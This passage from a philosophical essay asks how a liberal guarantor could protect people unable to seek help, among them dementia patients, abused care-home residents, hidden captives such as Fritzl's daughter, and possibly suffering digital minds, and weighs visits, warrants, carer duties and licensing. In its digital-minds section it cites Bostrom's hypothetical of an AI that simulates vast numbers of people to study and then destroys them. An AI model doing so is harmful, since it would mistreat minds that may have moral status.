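About 57 million people had dementia in 2021, according to the World Health Organization, and others lose the ability to make decisions through brain injury or mental illness. The loss is often partial, so a woman who can't manage her savings may still know that she dislikes her care home. Even if she left instructions while she was well, the guarantor has to find out how her carers treat her.

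Carers know about the abuse, but they have reasons not to report it. Yongjie Yon and colleagues combined surveys of staff in institutions for older people and found that 64 per cent admitted to some form of abuse, including psychological abuse and neglect, in the previous year. Anonymous surveys can therefore show roughly how common abuse is, but not which residents need help.

Even when someone speaks up, officials may not act. At Winterbourne View, a private hospital near Bristol for people with learning disabilities, a nurse reported abuse to the managers and to the national regulator. Little happened until the BBC broadcast secret recordings in 2011. Eleven staff later pleaded guilty to criminal charges. The regulator already had the information it needed, so more monitoring would not have helped unless someone had acted on what it found.

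Contentment is also poor evidence that a person is free. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that three people with learning disabilities had been deprived of their liberty, even though they lived in comfortable placements and did not object to them. Their carers supervised them continuously and would not have let them leave. "A gilded cage is still a cage," Lady Hale wrote in the lead judgment. She thought that such people needed regular independent checks on whether their care was right for them.

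This decision greatly widened the group entitled to a check. Applications in England to authorise such care rose from about 13,700 in the year before the judgment took effect to more than 137,000 in the year after, and local councils built up long backlogs. Even without a backlog, somebody would have to judge what a person who can't explain her wishes would want. If she says no, her visitor has to decide whether she means it, whereas the hermit can settle the matter by saying no at his door.

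### Captives nobody is looking for

Josef Fritzl held his daughter in a cellar under his house in Amstetten, Austria, for 24 years, until 2008. He made her write letters saying she had joined a sect, to explain her disappearance. She gave birth to seven children in the cellar. Fritzl brought three of them upstairs and claimed that she had left them on the doorstep. Social workers visited the house to check on those three but did not learn that anyone was in the cellar. Police discovered the captivity after a child still in the cellar fell seriously ill and Fritzl let her go to hospital.

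The house therefore had regular official visitors, and the authorities knew the daughter's name. They believed she had left of her own accord, so they weren't looking for her there. Better records might have helped if someone had compared the household's food and water use with the number of people supposed to live there. But a guarantor that investigated every such mismatch would also visit families with long-staying guests, leaking pipes or teenage sons who eat a lot.

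A sensor that detected people through walls would have found her, and would also have counted the people in every other house. A headcount is less intrusive than listening to what people say, but it can still expose a lover, a refugee or a woman hiding from her husband. Those people may need protection from anyone who could obtain the count.

### Digital minds and the inspection of computation

Nobody knows whether a digital mind could suffer. If none can, a guarantor that searched private computers for victims would invade people's privacy for nothing. Bostrom and Carl Shulman argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022) that if two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or silicon. A guarantee that covers everyone would then cover digital minds with experiences like ours.

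The owners of digital minds would control them more completely than any captor controls a human being. An owner could pause a mind before an inspection, delete its memory of being hurt, or show the inspector a happy copy. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a mind's consent is an unreliable safeguard when makers can engineer minds to agree, or make many copies of an unusually compliant one.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom also point out that digital minds might run much faster than human brains. If one ran 1,000 times faster, a day between inspections would feel to it like 2.7 years. A guarantor that promised to rescue such a mind within one of its own days would have to do so in about 86 seconds.

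The necessary hardware might not be rare. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform the tasks a human brain performs. A leading AI chip of 2022 could do about that many, at low precision. If performing those tasks would also produce a mind that can suffer, which is a separate question, a private individual could hold a captive on a single machine, creating the same problem as the "hell polis" on a far smaller scale.

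A guarantor could measure a computer's electricity use from outside, but a suffering mind and a weather forecast might use the same amount. To tell them apart, the guarantor would have to inspect the program or the contents of the memory. Because there is no agreed theory of which computations suffer, it would have to inspect a great many programs that merely might suffer.

Checking a program before it runs would not always be enough. A result Alan Turing proved in 1936 implies that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever reach a given step, such as starting a mind. The guarantor could allow only programs that come with a proof of what they will do, but this would ban many harmless ones. Otherwise it would have to monitor programs as they ran.

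This intrusion becomes much more serious if people run on computers. An uploaded person's thoughts are computations, so a guarantor that inspected every large computation could read them. It might exempt the computations that make up registered people and search only what else their computers run. But a sufficiently powerful upload could imagine another person in such detail that the imagined person was a mind too. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the mistreatment of minds within a computation "mind crime", and gives the example of an AI that simulates vast numbers of people to study them and then destroys them. An uploaded human might do the same on a smaller scale. To find and protect the victims, the guarantor would have to inspect every uploaded person's thoughts.

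International human rights law allows no restriction on private thought, partly because a thought by itself has never been able to imprison anyone. Uploads would weaken that reason, because an upload's thoughts might be able to imprison another mind. A liberal could still defend the rule, but would have to accept that some minds might suffer undetected.

Limiting a computer's memory could avoid the need to read thoughts. If an uploaded person needs memory M and the smallest mind that can suffer needs m, a computer with less than M + m has no room for a captive alongside its owner. Limiting speed would not work as well, because the owner could run the captive slowly. But nobody knows m, which might be tiny if simple minds can suffer, and a strict memory limit would prevent people from expanding their own minds.

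### Four limited answers

A liberal who rejects constant monitoring can still do something for these groups.

The guarantor could arrange regular contact with an outsider, such as a nurse who weighs every baby or an advocate who sees each care-home resident alone. This intrudes little on a family between visits, and the visitor may notice things nobody was looking for. But the visitor would miss harm that leaves no mark by the next visit, children too frightened to speak, and anyone whose existence is hidden. For a digital mind, the visitor would need proof that the owner hadn't edited it and that no other copies existed, which would again require inspecting the computer.

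The guarantor could instead inspect only on specific grounds, as the police do when they get a warrant. A scream, a bruise or a leaked file could justify searching one house or one computer without opening all the others. Most people would keep their privacy, and a court could check the reasons for each search. But, like ordinary policing, this would miss every victim who gives outsiders no grounds for suspicion. If the guarantor lowers the standard for a search to reach them, the policy comes closer to the Scottish scheme.

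Duties on carers are even less intrusive. The law can require parents to feed a child, care-home staff to report injuries, and the owner of a digital mind to keep it above the floor. Bostrom and Shulman hold that the creators of AIs with moral status have an obligation to consider their welfare. A duty can improve the conduct of carers who are careless or unsure what to do, and it gives a colleague who speaks up some protection against being called disloyal. It does little when only the abuser knows about the abuse.

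A government could require a licence before anyone creates a digital mind. Applicants might have to show what kind of mind they planned to make, how they would provide for it and how an outsider could reach it. Since few companies make advanced chips, the government could require them to make chips that can't run unlicensed minds. This would miss minds on older or secretly built hardware, and minds that someone created by accident without knowing that the program could suffer. Officials also couldn't tell from a licence how its holder treated the mind afterwards.

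The philosopher Hugh LaFollette proposed in 1980 that governments license human parents too, noting that they already vet people who want to adopt. Most liberals would find this intolerable because it would let the state decide who may have children. Uploads who wanted to copy themselves could object to licences for digital minds for the same reason. Their case is weaker in one respect, since an upload could make a million copies in an afternoon, but a government that refused a licence would still prevent someone from having descendants.

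Using several of these methods together would catch more victims than any one of them, but their failures are not independent. A man who keeps a child's birth secret also keeps the child away from nurses, gives the neighbours nothing to report and is the only carer on whom a duty could fall. If the failures were independent, and contact, inspection and duties each missed 30 per cent of victims, all three together would miss only 2.7 per cent.
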